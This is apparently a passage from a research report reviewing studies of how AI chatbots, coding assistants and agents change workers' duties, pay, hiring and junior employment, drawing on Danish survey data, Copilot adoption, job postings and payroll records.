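The best evidence on how often AI brings new duties comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, such as accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of each worker's monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024, so their results on pay and employment don't depend on what workers remember or choose to report.

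The survey covered chatbots, which mostly act as assistants. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 8% of people who had used one at work had taken on entirely new tasks because of it. The share was about 17% where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided a company chatbot or offered training. About 60% of respondents had used a chatbot at work, so roughly one respondent in ten had a new task.

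Respondents described these tasks in their own words, and two coders sorted the answers. Between 53% and 91% of the new tasks involved AI directly, depending on the occupation. The others included meeting customers in the time a chatbot had saved. The table breaks down the tasks that involved AI directly.

| Kind of AI task | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Producing content, ideas and analysis | 42% | A marketer prompts a chatbot for product descriptions and refines them |
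| Checking quality, ethics and compliance | 35% | A teacher looks for homework that AI wrote |
| Fitting AI into the workplace | 26% | A lawyer writes the organisation's rules for using AI |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, probably because some tasks fall into two categories. Writing rules for AI, for example, is both a compliance task and a way of fitting AI into the workplace.

Much of the first group is old work done in a new way. The marketer, for example, used to write the product descriptions without a chatbot. The second group is closest to supervision. Some of the third may be temporary, and Humlum and Vestergaard think its size probably reflects an early phase when firms are still working out how to use the technology.

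AI can also create new duties for people who don't use it. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot for work reported extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. A school could therefore have this extra work even if it hadn't adopted AI.

### No measurable change in hours or employment

Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that did not, before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Employment changed similarly in both groups, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than 2%. Hiring, departures and the share of workers aged 22 to 25 did not change measurably either. Adding a company chatbot and training to the encouragement made no detectable difference.

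Chatbot users' recorded hours did not change relative to non-users'. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. This fits with employers adding new duties to existing jobs, because workers can do the new tasks in the time they save.

The study rules out large numbers of new jobs, but it could miss a few. Suppose ten people in a workplace of 100 each have a new task that takes four hours a week, which adds up to 40 hours, or one full-time job. If the workplace hired someone to do all of it, employment would rise by 1%, which is too little for the study to detect. Official records may also miss unpaid overtime, so someone who checks AI output in the evening might appear to work the same hours as before.

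The comparison probably understates the effect of chatbots, because about 41% of workers had used one even where their employer did nothing to encourage it. It also leaves out jobs at the companies that build and install AI tools. The records end in December 2024, when agents were still rare. The Danish result may not hold for agents, which could save much more time than chatbots and produce much more for people to check.

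Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. By December 2024 they were also working more hours in their latest occupation, a difference of about 4% of a full-time job. The effect was strongest in IT support, followed by office work, where newcomers don't need a licence and can largely choose their own tools. AI may therefore have helped people move into existing kinds of jobs, even though employment did not grow at the workplaces that encouraged its use.

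### Who does the reviewing in large companies

Interviews show more directly why new duties stay with existing staff. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on more than 20 companies that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied between 2023 and 2025. Most were large, established firms in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing. Where they used generative AI, people tended to move from doing a task to overseeing it. In some companies, for example, customer service staff now monitor a bot's conversation with a customer instead of talking to the customer themselves.

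The table shows four uses of AI that companies in the study tested or planned.

| Work | Before AI | With AI | Who reviews the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network | Doctors and nurses wrote them | AI drafts them | The same doctors and nurses |
| Notes on patients' visits at Mass General Brigham | An office abroad wrote them from recordings | AI writes them from recordings | The patient's doctor, as before |
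| Applications for drug approval at Bristol Myers Squibb | Staff gathered material from many experts | AI drafts sections from internal documents | Staff who know the subject |
| Proposals to clients at MFS, an investment firm | A team gathered answers from experts | AI drafts the answers | The same team |

In all four cases, the reviewer needs much the same knowledge as the person who used to do or approve the work. A doctor who can write a good reply to a patient can also tell whether a draft is safe to send, so the hospital has no reason to hire a separate reviewer. Most of this reviewing doesn't meet the condition that the new duty should need different skills from the old work.

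Setting up AI systems needs different skills, but a large company may already employ people who have them. One insurer in the study, which Armstrong and Shah call Lambda, had built a large data science team years before generative AI arrived. In 2023 its employees proposed more than 300 uses for the technology, and the company selected about 30. The data science team built a private chatbot, which thousands of employees learned to use from a ten-minute tutorial. A smaller insurer without such a team would have to hire specialists or pay a supplier, and if it paid a supplier, any new jobs would be at the supplier.

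The study describes how roles changed but does not measure employment. The researchers often interviewed managers rather than the people whose work had changed, and managers may overlook extra work their staff take on. A grant from Google, which sells AI tools, paid for part of the research.

Workers in Singapore are also increasingly taking on the role of managing AI agents as companies adopt them, according to CNA's *More Singapore workers managing bots as firms ramp up AI use* (2026). Wong (2026), in *Agentic AI*, uses the title "AI agent manager" and mentions concerns about what the change could mean for junior employees. These workers may well be existing staff with a new duty, so the reports are evidence that the work exists, but not that firms have created new jobs for it.

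American employers also seem to retrain people more often than they hire. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that more than a third of service firms that use AI were teaching their workers to use it, according to TechRadar's *The AI layoffs may have finally ended*. About 13% of service firms said AI had led them to hire more people, often to help them use it, while 15% said they were hiring fewer than they otherwise would have.

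### New titles, new names and mere mentions

Job advertisements should show whether firms are creating jobs for agent-related work, but counting those that mention AI can mislead. Some are for work that hardly existed before, some are for old jobs with new names, and others are for accountants or nurses who are familiar with AI.

A government agency in Singapore studied more than 300,000 job postings a year. About 60% of the 2025 postings that mentioned AI were for non-technical roles, according to AsiaOne's *About 60% of AI-linked job postings in 2025 were for non-tech roles* (2026). This shows that demand for some knowledge of AI has spread well beyond software teams. But non-technical postings that mentioned AI were a smaller share of all postings, and most of them might be for ordinary jobs with one extra line in the description.

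Gibson (2026), in *Human-AI collaboration hiring accelerates as industries redesign work*, names 16 postings from an analysis by the research company GlobalData. GlobalData found that jobs referring to work between people and AI continued to grow in the second quarter of 2026. The 16 examples illustrate how hard the postings are to classify:

- Chubb, an insurer, advertised for a vice-president to decide which work employees keep and which they delegate to agents. Few insurers can have needed this before agents existed, so it is probably new work.
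- Boston Scientific, which makes medical devices, wanted a human resources director to create groups of AI-related jobs and plan how people and AI hand work to each other. Human resources directors have long redesigned jobs after a change in technology, so this looks like a familiar role with a new subject.
- Vantive Health advertised for a director of human factors engineering, the design of equipment that people can use safely. That profession is decades older than AI agents, and the posting only adds interactions with AI to its scope.

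Five of the 16 job titles, including the one at Vantive Health, do not refer to AI or agents. A search of titles would therefore miss these jobs, while a search of full descriptions would count them along with the post at Chubb.

All 16 postings are for directors, vice-presidents or more senior staff, although vice-president is a middle rank at many American banks. GlobalData may have picked senior posts because they make better examples. But seniority also fits the work, because most of these people would design how a company uses AI and few would check the AI's output every day. A company needs about the same amount of design work whether its agents handle 10,000 cases a month or 100,000, so many companies could create these posts without any one of them needing many.

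Suppliers have created titles too, such as forward-deployed engineer. These engineers work with a customer to build the supplier's software into the customer's operations. Software companies have long employed people to do this under titles such as implementation consultant, so a sudden rise in postings for forward-deployed engineers could come partly from renaming existing jobs. To find out how much of the rise is renaming, a researcher would have to compare the duties in the new postings with those in earlier ones and check whether postings under the old titles had fallen.

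Even a correct count of job postings for new work could overstate how many jobs were added, because a company can advertise a job and never fill it, or fill it with someone whose old job then disappears.

### Review and labelling outside the firm

Companies outsource some supervision and related work. Data labellers mark or rate the examples AI models learn from, for instance by choosing the better of two answers. Outsourced reviewers check output at a contractor's office, often in another country. This work meets the conditions for separate posts better than most reviewing inside a firm, because a contractor can combine work from many customers to fill a working week, and its staff are independent of whoever produced the output. But these posts don't appear in the adopting firm's headcount.

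Mass General Brigham's experience with visit notes suggests that such jobs might not last long. Before it tested AI, the hospital network had tried sending recordings of visits to medical professionals abroad, who wrote the notes and added the codes that insurers need for payment. Armstrong and Shah describe an AI tool meant to take over that whole job. Doctors read and approved the notes under both arrangements.

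Suppose a hospital has 100,000 visits a month, each note takes ten minutes to write, and the doctor takes two minutes to check it. The table shows what happens if AI takes over the writing, and what happens if doctors then need an extra minute to check each note.

| | Hours a month at the contractor | Hours a month for the hospital's doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor writes the notes | 16,700 | 3,300 |
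| AI writes the notes | 0 | 3,300 |
| AI writes the notes, and checking takes a minute longer | 0 | 5,000 |

In the last row, a study of the hospital alone would find that AI had raised the hospital's need for human work by 1,700 hours a month, or about ten full-time doctors. It would not count the roughly 104 full-time posts lost at the contractor.

Developers need newly labelled examples when they train a model for a new kind of task, and they need labellers with more expertise as the tasks become harder. Models can already label simple images, so people who do this work face competition from them. A doctor or lawyer who rates the work of a medical or legal agent will be harder to replace, though each rating may help improve the next agent. Labelling could therefore shift towards better-qualified people even if total hours fell.

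### Whether managing agents raises pay

In Denmark, employers did not pay workers more for added duties. Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in earnings among chatbot users relative to non-users, and their average estimates rule out effects of more than 2%. Workers with new AI-related tasks did no better, nor did those who said a chatbot saved them more than an hour a day. Among users, 97.7% said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

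Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but the gap existed before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots cannot have caused it. A simpler comparison would not have shown this. Humlum and Vestergaard compare the gap with 1990s research on office computers, whose users also earned more, largely because better-paid people were more likely to have one. The pay of agent managers could easily be misread in the same way. If a firm asks its most capable employees to manage agents, they will earn more than their colleagues even if the firm pays nothing extra for the duty.

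Danish workers who used chatbots and changed occupation saw their earnings grow by 12 percentage points more than those of other Danish workers between November 2022 and December 2024. But many people change occupation because the new job pays better, and most of the comparison group had not changed occupation. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of the gain, if any, came from AI.

Employers in Singapore told the staffing company ManpowerGroup that they were willing to pay more for AI and soft skills, although they were cautious about hiring in the next quarter (Salim, 2026, *S'pore firms willing to pay higher wages for AI, soft skills*). An AI skill can mean anything from building a model to writing a good prompt, and willingness to pay is weaker evidence than payroll records.

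Older kinds of automation suggest that pay will vary a lot. Armstrong and Shah note that people who oversee nuclear power stations generally have interesting, well-paid jobs, while people who oversee automated factory machines often earn less, and their jobs are harder to fill. They expect a similar range with generative AI, from tedious review of its output to skilled work interpreting results and finding faults.

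The claims firm might have to pay more to a supervisor who can spot an unfair settlement that looks correct, because rival insurers would want that person too. It has less reason to pay extra for checking that an agent filled in every field on a form. Many people can learn to do that in a few minutes, and software could soon do it instead.

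## What happened to hiring at firms that adopted AI

Firms that give most new duties to existing staff may still hire more or fewer people than before. Four large studies looked for such changes in employment records and job advertisements, with conflicting results. Three link AI to less hiring, fewer junior employees or fewer advertisements. The fourth found that small firms that spent heavily on AI grew faster than similar firms.

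### Why adopters are a poor match for other firms

Comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not can overstate AI's effect on hiring, a problem economists call selection. A fast-growing firm has both the money to buy new software and a reason to hire, so it would probably have hired more than other firms even without AI.

Comparing hiring at adopters with hiring at other firms can be very misleading, because the two groups may already differ before adoption. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, at 5,414 multinational firms with 45 million employees. Before the version for large firms went on sale in January 2023, future adopters were already bigger than other firms, hired more people each month, and employed a larger share of technical staff and a smaller share of juniors.

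The table shows what two simple comparisons suggest about Copilot's effect on technical staff.

| Comparison | Hiring | Headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after each firm's own adoption | −5.1% | +1.8% |
| Adopters against firms that never adopted, before and after ChatGPT's release | −10.1% | +6.7% |

Firms that later adopted AI hired unusually fast in the technology boom of 2021 and slowed down in 2022. Because of this, AI can appear to destroy jobs in the hiring column and create them in the headcount column, even if it has no effect on either.

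Suppose a software firm starts 2021 with 1,000 technical staff, and 15 leave each month. It hires 30 a month in 2021 and 20 a month from 2022 on, after the boom ends. In January 2023 it buys Copilot, which affects neither hiring nor departures. Its hiring that year is still 20% below the average for the previous two years, and its average headcount is about 10% higher.

A further complication is that a general slump in technical hiring began in March 2022, ten months before Copilot's launch. Even firms that never adopted Copilot reduced their monthly hiring from 2.7% of technical staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024.

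### Contract reviews scheduled before Copilot went on sale

To isolate Copilot's effect, Raymond and Dillon used an instrument, a factor that led some firms to adopt Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. They based it on how large companies buy software.

All the firms already used GitHub's non-AI platform for storing and reviewing code. Each firm brought together its legal, security and purchasing staff for regular contract reviews with GitHub. Buying Copilot at any other time meant assembling these staff specially, so a firm with a review in February 2023 tended to adopt Copilot sooner than one with a review in November. Raymond and Dillon took the review dates from GitHub's records for December 2022, the month before the launch, and compared firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for theirs.

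A year after the review, firms were 19 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms that had not yet had one. Their monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. The review had changed adoption at only about one firm in five, so if Copilot caused the whole fall in hiring, the fall at those firms must have been about five times as large:

**effect of adopting = effect of the review on hiring ÷ effect of the review on adoption**

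The study uses logarithms for percentage changes. The change in monthly hiring is −0.079 ÷ 0.193 = −0.41, or a fall of about 34%. The same calculation with quarterly data gives a fall of 29%, from about 55 technical hires a quarter to 39.

The 29% estimate applies to firms that adopted Copilot because the review made it easier, and firms that would have bought it anyway may have reacted differently. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9% and so includes no effect. The 7.6% estimate is more precise, with an interval from about 0.5% to 14%. There is therefore good evidence that hiring fell after the reviews, but much weaker evidence of how far it fell at the firms that adopted Copilot because of them.

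Average technical hiring across all the firms fell from about 55 a quarter in 2022 to 39 in 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10% and 51% of that decline to Copilot, depending on how many firms they assume reacted in the same way. The rest could have come from higher interest rates, a correction after firms overhired in the pandemic, or other uses of AI.

The method would fail if the reviews affected hiring in some other way, for example because firms also set their budgets then. Several checks count against this:

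- Reviews held before Copilot's launch had no detectable effect on technical hiring.
- After the later reviews, firms did not hire fewer accountants, as they probably would have in a general cost-cutting round.
- Technical hiring began to fall only about five months after a review, whereas a budget cut would probably have shown up sooner.

Firms with early reviews were larger on average, because GitHub's sales staff had pursued the biggest customers at the start of the year. But the results hardly changed when Raymond and Dillon allowed for different hiring trends by size and industry.

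### Fewer junior programmers and no sign of layoffs

Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in the number of people leaving technical jobs, and they can rule out an increase of more than about 12%. Firms advertised 14% fewer technical vacancies but filled them as quickly as before, which suggests that the firms wanted fewer people rather than had trouble finding them.

Technical headcount did not change detectably either, but one year is too short for a 7.6% fall in hiring to show. The average firm had 823 technical staff and hired about 18 a month. If departures stayed the same, hiring 7.6% fewer people for a year would leave it with 16 fewer technical staff, or 2%, and hiring 29% fewer would leave it with about 60 fewer, or 7%. Headcount fell by an estimated 1.6%, which is consistent with the smaller fall in hiring but too close to zero to distinguish from no change.

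Among technical jobs, hiring fell for those that were both junior and heavy on coding. Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to estimate how much of each role consisted of writing, testing and debugging code, based on job descriptions for posts that began before Copilot's launch. The share ranged from 47% for software engineers to 5% for design engineers. At the firms that adopted because of a review, the implied fall in hiring of junior software engineers was about 40%. Hiring of experienced software engineers, and of systems and infrastructure engineers, showed no detectable change.

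Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into roles with a lot of coding. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption reduced this to 52%.

A likely reason is that much junior coding is routine. Experienced engineers also write code, but they combine it with designing systems and taking responsibility for them, and this work is harder to separate from the rest of the job.

In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI assistants benefit the least knowledgeable workers, yet firms responded to Copilot by hiring fewer beginners. One possible reason is that senior staff use it to do work they used to give to beginners.

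Jobs for experienced workers also became harder to get from outside the firm. New hires into experienced software engineering roles were about 1.3 years further past their first degree than earlier hires, and the share with a graduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points. External hiring into these roles fell by about 13%, while internal appointments showed no detectable change. This fits the view that AI shifts work towards experienced staff without adding jobs.

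Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. Microsoft might benefit from evidence that Copilot saves labour, but it would benefit less from the finding that large customers cut junior hiring.

### Employers that advertised for AI integrators

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied a much wider range of American firms and found a similar change in junior employment. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for "GenAI integrators", people who would build generative AI into the firm's own work. To find these advertisements, they searched almost 199 million job advertisements for words such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to remove those that only mentioned AI in passing.

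This left 131,845 advertisements from 10,433 firms. Those firms made up less than 4% of the sample but had 16% of the jobs. They had 546 employees on average, compared with 108 at other firms.

Until the end of 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and other firms. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. Most of the junior decline came from slower hiring. Fewer juniors also left, but this offset only part of the fall in hiring.

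Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors at the same firm and again found a fall of about 9%. This comparison removes the effect of anything that happened to the whole firm, such as the loss of a big customer, but not the effect of a shock that affected juniors more than seniors and was worse at adopters.

The main comparison is weak on timing because it counts all eventual adopters as adopters from the beginning. Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month posted their first integrator advertisement, so only about 5% of the eventual adopters had posted one by the end of 2022. Junior employment must therefore have started to fall at many of these firms before they had advertised for anyone to introduce AI.

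Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. In that case, some of the hiring could return if AI performs worse than managers expected. The end of the technology boom could also have hit juniors at these firms especially hard. However, the decline persisted when Hosseini and Lichtinger allowed for different trends in each industry, and they found no sign that rising interest rates had affected juniors at adopters differently from juniors at other firms.

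A second comparison tracks each firm before and after its first integrator advertisement. In the eight quarters before the advertisement, adopters and other firms did not differ significantly. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after it and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This is better evidence that adoption mattered, although firms still chose when to adopt, whereas in the contract-review design they largely did not.

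The integrator advertisements are evidence of new work, averaging about 13 per adopter over three and a half years. An adopter of average size with the average share of juniors would have about 225 junior employees, so a 9% fall would mean about 20 fewer. The new roles might therefore have offset much of the loss in headcount. But a few big firms may have placed most of the advertisements, and some vacancies probably went unfilled or went to existing staff. Graduates who would have got the junior jobs may also not be qualified to introduce AI across a company.

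### Share prices as a measure of exposure to agents

The data in both studies end in the first half of 2025, before the large rise in agent use. Borri and colleagues cover the later period, but they do not observe which firms use agents. They infer each firm's exposure from its share price and call the result its "agentic beta".

A firm's beta measures how closely its share returns over 26 weeks move with weekly growth in agentic tokens on OpenRouter, after allowing for movements in the whole stock market. A firm has a positive beta if its shares tend to do better than expected in weeks when agent use grows quickly. Health companies had the most negative average beta. Their shares returned about 0.5% less than expected in a week when growth in agent use was one standard deviation (about 36 percentage points) above normal.

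Borri and colleagues then compared beta with later job advertisements at 1,784 listed American companies. A beta one standard deviation higher predicted 2.11% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months and 3.20% lower growth over nine. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average firm and one more exposed than five in six firms.

Share prices could predict hiring simply because investors had already heard about a firm's plans. Borri and colleagues therefore also studied a single event, the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025, which was a major update to Anthropic's coding agent. They fixed each firm's beta three days before the release, so the market's reaction could not affect it.

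Before the release, growth in job advertisements did not differ detectably between more and less exposed firms. In the six months afterwards, it was 4.73% lower for each standard deviation of beta. The most exposed quarter of firms advertised about 6% fewer jobs than before the release, while the least exposed quarter advertised about 1% more.

The decline was again among less senior jobs. After controlling for general AI exposure, a beta one standard deviation higher predicted 4.5% lower growth in advertisements for non-senior jobs. For senior jobs, the estimate was 0.4% and not statistically significant. Average advertised pay did not fall, possibly in part because senior jobs made up a larger share of the advertisements.

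Exposure is different from adoption, because a firm's shares may rise with agent use if it sells agents, supplies the computers they run on or does well in the same weeks. To check their measure, Borri and colleagues searched companies' annual and quarterly reports for mentions of AI agents. On average, 5.5% of companies mentioned them in the following six months, and companies with exposure one standard deviation higher were 1.4 percentage points more likely to do so. The link is statistically clear but weak, since about 93% of companies at that higher level of exposure still did not mention agents.

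The results by industry are also hard to explain. Borri and colleagues found a significant decline after the release only at health companies, where job advertisements grew by 6.7% less for each standard deviation of beta. They found no significant decline at high-technology and telecommunications companies. Claude Code mainly writes software, so technology companies should have shown a decline first if coding agents had mainly replaced programmers. Perhaps those companies also gained business from agents and hired for that reason, or perhaps beta reflected something else that happened to exposed firms in the same months.

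A fall in job advertisements does not always mean a fall in hiring. A company can fill several posts from one advertisement, or promote someone without advertising the post. Fewer resignations also reduce advertising without reducing employment. If a firm of 1,000 people replaces 140 leavers in a year instead of 150, it needs about 7% fewer advertisements to keep the same headcount.

### Growth at the heaviest AI spenders

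The main evidence that adopters hire more comes from company payments. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched payments to AI suppliers with staff records for 21,559 American firms. The payment data came from Ramp, which handles company cards and bills. A firm counted as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spent at least $100 on AI.

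The third of adopters with the highest AI spending per employee averaged $33.67 a month over the first three months, and the rest averaged $2.78.

| | Heavy spenders | Light spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 1,664 | 3,969 |
| Average headcount before adoption | 27 | 193 |
| Median headcount growth in the year before adoption | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| Change in headcount, average over two years | +10.2% | No detectable change |
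| Change in entry-level headcount | +12.0% | No detectable change |

The last two rows compare each group with similar firms that adopted AI later. Kharazian and colleagues chose this comparison because firms that never adopted had already been growing much more slowly, at a median of 1.6% a year. Light spenders seemed to gain 6.5% in headcount relative to firms that never adopted, but the gain disappeared when they were compared with later adopters.

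At firms that spent heavily on AI, employment rose in engineering, sales, administration and customer service, and the entry-level share of staff rose by about one percentage point. This differs from Anthropic, where the number of junior technical staff probably grew while their share fell.

Comparing adopters with firms that adopted later removes some selection bias, but not all of it. For example, a start-up of 27 people might raise money from investors in March, buy AI subscriptions in April and hire five people by Christmas, while another of the same size does the same a year later. In the first year, the five hires would be counted as an effect of AI, even though the investors' money paid for them. This example is realistic because about a third of all adopters had venture capital, compared with less than a tenth of firms that never adopted.

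The data show signs of this problem. In three of the 11 months tested before adoption, heavy spenders' headcount already differed measurably from the comparison firms'. The estimated gain also became very large, reaching 21% after a year and 32% after 18 months.

A firm of 27 people that spent at the average rate for heavy spenders paid about $900 a month for AI at first. The tools might have helped it win enough business to hire three more people, but a firm that was about to expand anyway would look the same in these data.

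Kharazian and colleagues' definition of heavy spending may also make growing firms more likely to qualify, because it divides the first three months' spending by headcount before adoption. If a firm of ten people quickly hires five more and buys subscriptions for all 15, it appears to spend 50% more per employee than it does. This effect is probably small, since heavy spenders' headcount was only about 2% above the comparison three months after adoption.

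The gain was statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software, internet and media firms. Heavy spenders in that sector grew by 13.4%, and their headcount had not differed measurably from the comparison firms' before adoption. This result is the most convincing part of the study. It also fits the productivity effect, because a software firm can sell what its programmers write. The estimates for finance, manufacturing, trade and consumer services were close to zero or too imprecise to interpret.

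Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, and Simon works for Revelio Labs, which supplied the staff records. They advise young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one that uses AI, and tell readers to be sceptical when executives blame AI for layoffs. Their results do not justify such general advice, because seven in ten of the adopters they classified were light spenders and showed no gain. But they do publish the evidence on earlier growth that weakens their main result.

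### Why the results differ

| Study | Firms | Technology | Data end | Conclusion the design supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | Large multinationals | A coding assistant | June 2025 | Copilot led firms to hire fewer technical staff, mainly juniors who write code |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Mostly mid-sized and large adopters | Generative AI of any kind | March 2025 | Junior employment fell at adopters, and AI is a likely cause |
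| Borri and colleagues | Listed companies | Agents | July 2026 | Firms whose shares rise with agent use later advertised fewer jobs |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Small heavy spenders, larger light ones | Any paid AI | February 2026 | Small firms that spent heavily on AI also grew quickly |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Raymond and Dillon found that hiring fell, which is compatible with Kharazian's finding that headcount didn't change at firms that spent little on AI. The fall in hiring also fits Anthropic's interviews with its customers, most of whom reported less hiring but few layoffs.

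Hosseini and Lichtinger found 9% fewer junior employees at firms that adopted AI, while Kharazian and colleagues found 12% more at firms that spent heavily on it. Both studies counted employees and used the same seniority levels from Revelio Labs, so the conflict needs an explanation other than how they measured junior staff.

The type of firm probably explains part of it. Unlike a small software company, a bank has many programmers who maintain its own systems, and cheaper maintenance won't bring in many more depositors. Raymond and Dillon also expect that smaller and younger firms might respond to cheaper software by producing and hiring more. Nobody has yet tested this with a design as strong as theirs, so selection could still account for much of the growth at heavy spenders.

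Small firms would also have to grow a lot to offset a modest fall at large ones. The heavy spenders in Kharazian's sample employed about 44,000 people, so a 10% gain is about 4,500 jobs. In Raymond and Dillon's lowest estimate, Copilot caused a tenth of the decline in technical hiring at the firms they studied, or about 37,000 fewer hires a year. The two samples cover different parts of the economy, so these numbers show only the difference in scale.

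Evidence from listed companies also points to slower employment growth. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, searched companies' quarterly calls with investors for statements that the company was using AI. They matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector. From late 2022, employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly at adopters than at the matched companies. Before then, growth at the two groups did not differ significantly.

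Matching makes the two groups alike in size, past growth and profit margins, but a company may start talking about AI just as it plans a restructuring. Rice and Guerrini also warn that talking about AI is not the same as adopting it. Their results fit the fall in hiring at large firms but are weaker evidence that AI caused it.

Differences in the staff records are unlikely to explain the conflict, because three of the four main studies used Revelio's data, which come largely from LinkedIn profiles. Raymond and Dillon share this source with Hosseini and Lichtinger, so their results are not fully independent. If recent graduates are slow to add a first job to their profiles, both studies would miss some junior hires. This would create a false effect only if graduates at firms that adopted AI were slower to update their profiles than graduates elsewhere. Hosseini and Lichtinger downloaded the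 records again in April 2026 to pick up late additions.

The studies also cover different periods, and the technology changed between them. Hampole and colleagues found that growth offset most of the lost demand for labour, but they studied mostly older kinds of AI. The Copilot study covers the first years of generative AI, when Copilot mostly suggested code and answered questions. Its data end before business versions of coding agents such as Claude Code arrived. Some of the heavy spenders in Kharazian's study paid for coding agents, but the study does not separate them from firms that bought other AI tools.

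The strongest causal evidence concerns an AI assistant, and the best evidence on agents does not show which firms used them. Raymond and Dillon expect agents could replace more of the work that juniors do than Copilot did, or begin to replace experienced staff. They also think firms could start hiring juniors again if they later run short of senior engineers or if the expected productivity gains do not arrive.

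Their method could be used to find out. Software companies often sell new AI products and larger token budgets to existing customers at contract reviews, whose dates are set in advance. A researcher with those dates could compare firms that could buy agents early with firms that had to wait, and follow both groups long enough to see changes in headcount as well as hiring.

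## Effects on new entrants, contractors and competing firms

A firm that needs less human work can cut back without laying off staff. It can leave vacancies empty, stop buying work from outside, or use its lower costs to win customers from a rival. In each case, people outside the firm lose work.

Suppose the claims firm has 63 employees and drops a plan to hire five graduates. It stops paying freelancers for 320 hours of report writing a month, which is about two full-time jobs. It also wins 1,600 claims a month from a rival whose staff spent an hour on each, which is about ten more jobs. The firm still employs 63 people, so a study of its staff records would miss the loss of work for 17 people elsewhere.

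To find such losses, researchers have to compare occupations, markets or whole economies. It is harder to attribute the losses to AI at that level, because many other things in an economy change at the same time.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on new entrants comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues, and measured how employment had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

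| Group of employees | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22 to 25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed groups | −11% |
| Aged 35 to 49, two most exposed groups | About +10% |

Young people's employment in the exposed occupations now stands at 89% of its 2022 level. That is 19% below the 110% it would have reached if it had also grown by 10%. The shortfall, calculated the same way, was 15% in July 2025.

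About half of this shortfall comes from jobs that disappeared, and the other half from growth that the exposed occupations missed. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also finds a relative decline for young people in exposed jobs, but warns that this does not establish a general loss of employment among the young.

Fewer young people were hired into exposed occupations, but the rate at which young workers left those jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed occupations. The decline in hiring fits the drop in junior coding hires that Raymond and Dillon found after firms adopted Copilot, and the falling junior share of Anthropic's technical hires.

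The decline also varied with how people used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on Claude conversations to separate uses that automate a task from uses that help a person do it. Where the share of automating uses was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. For workers over 40, the difference was less than one point. Uses that help a person had no such link to young people's employment. Agents automate tasks by design, so if AI caused this pattern, a shift from assistants to agents could strengthen it.

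### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive, not causal. They tested several other explanations by repeating the comparison between the most and least exposed groups of occupations after allowing for each one. These estimates use firms that ADP has covered since 2018.

| What the comparison allows for | Employment growth at ages 22 to 25, most exposed minus least exposed group |
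|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points, not distinguishable from zero |

The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates discourage hiring. Allowing for them barely changes the result. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on changes before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss effects on office work. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* likewise concludes that its own measure is too weak to rule out interest rates as a cause. The gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is stronger evidence against that explanation.

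Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. This pattern cannot explain much of the gap, which is almost as large when technology firms are excluded and unchanged when computer occupations are excluded.

The timing is a more serious problem. According to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), people who graduated between 2021 and 2023 entered highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates and took longer to find a first job. Both changes began before ChatGPT's release. The paper also cites Federal Reserve Bank of New York research showing that job ads for junior and senior positions in highly exposed occupations fell at similar rates. If AI had mainly replaced beginners, ads for junior positions should have fallen faster.

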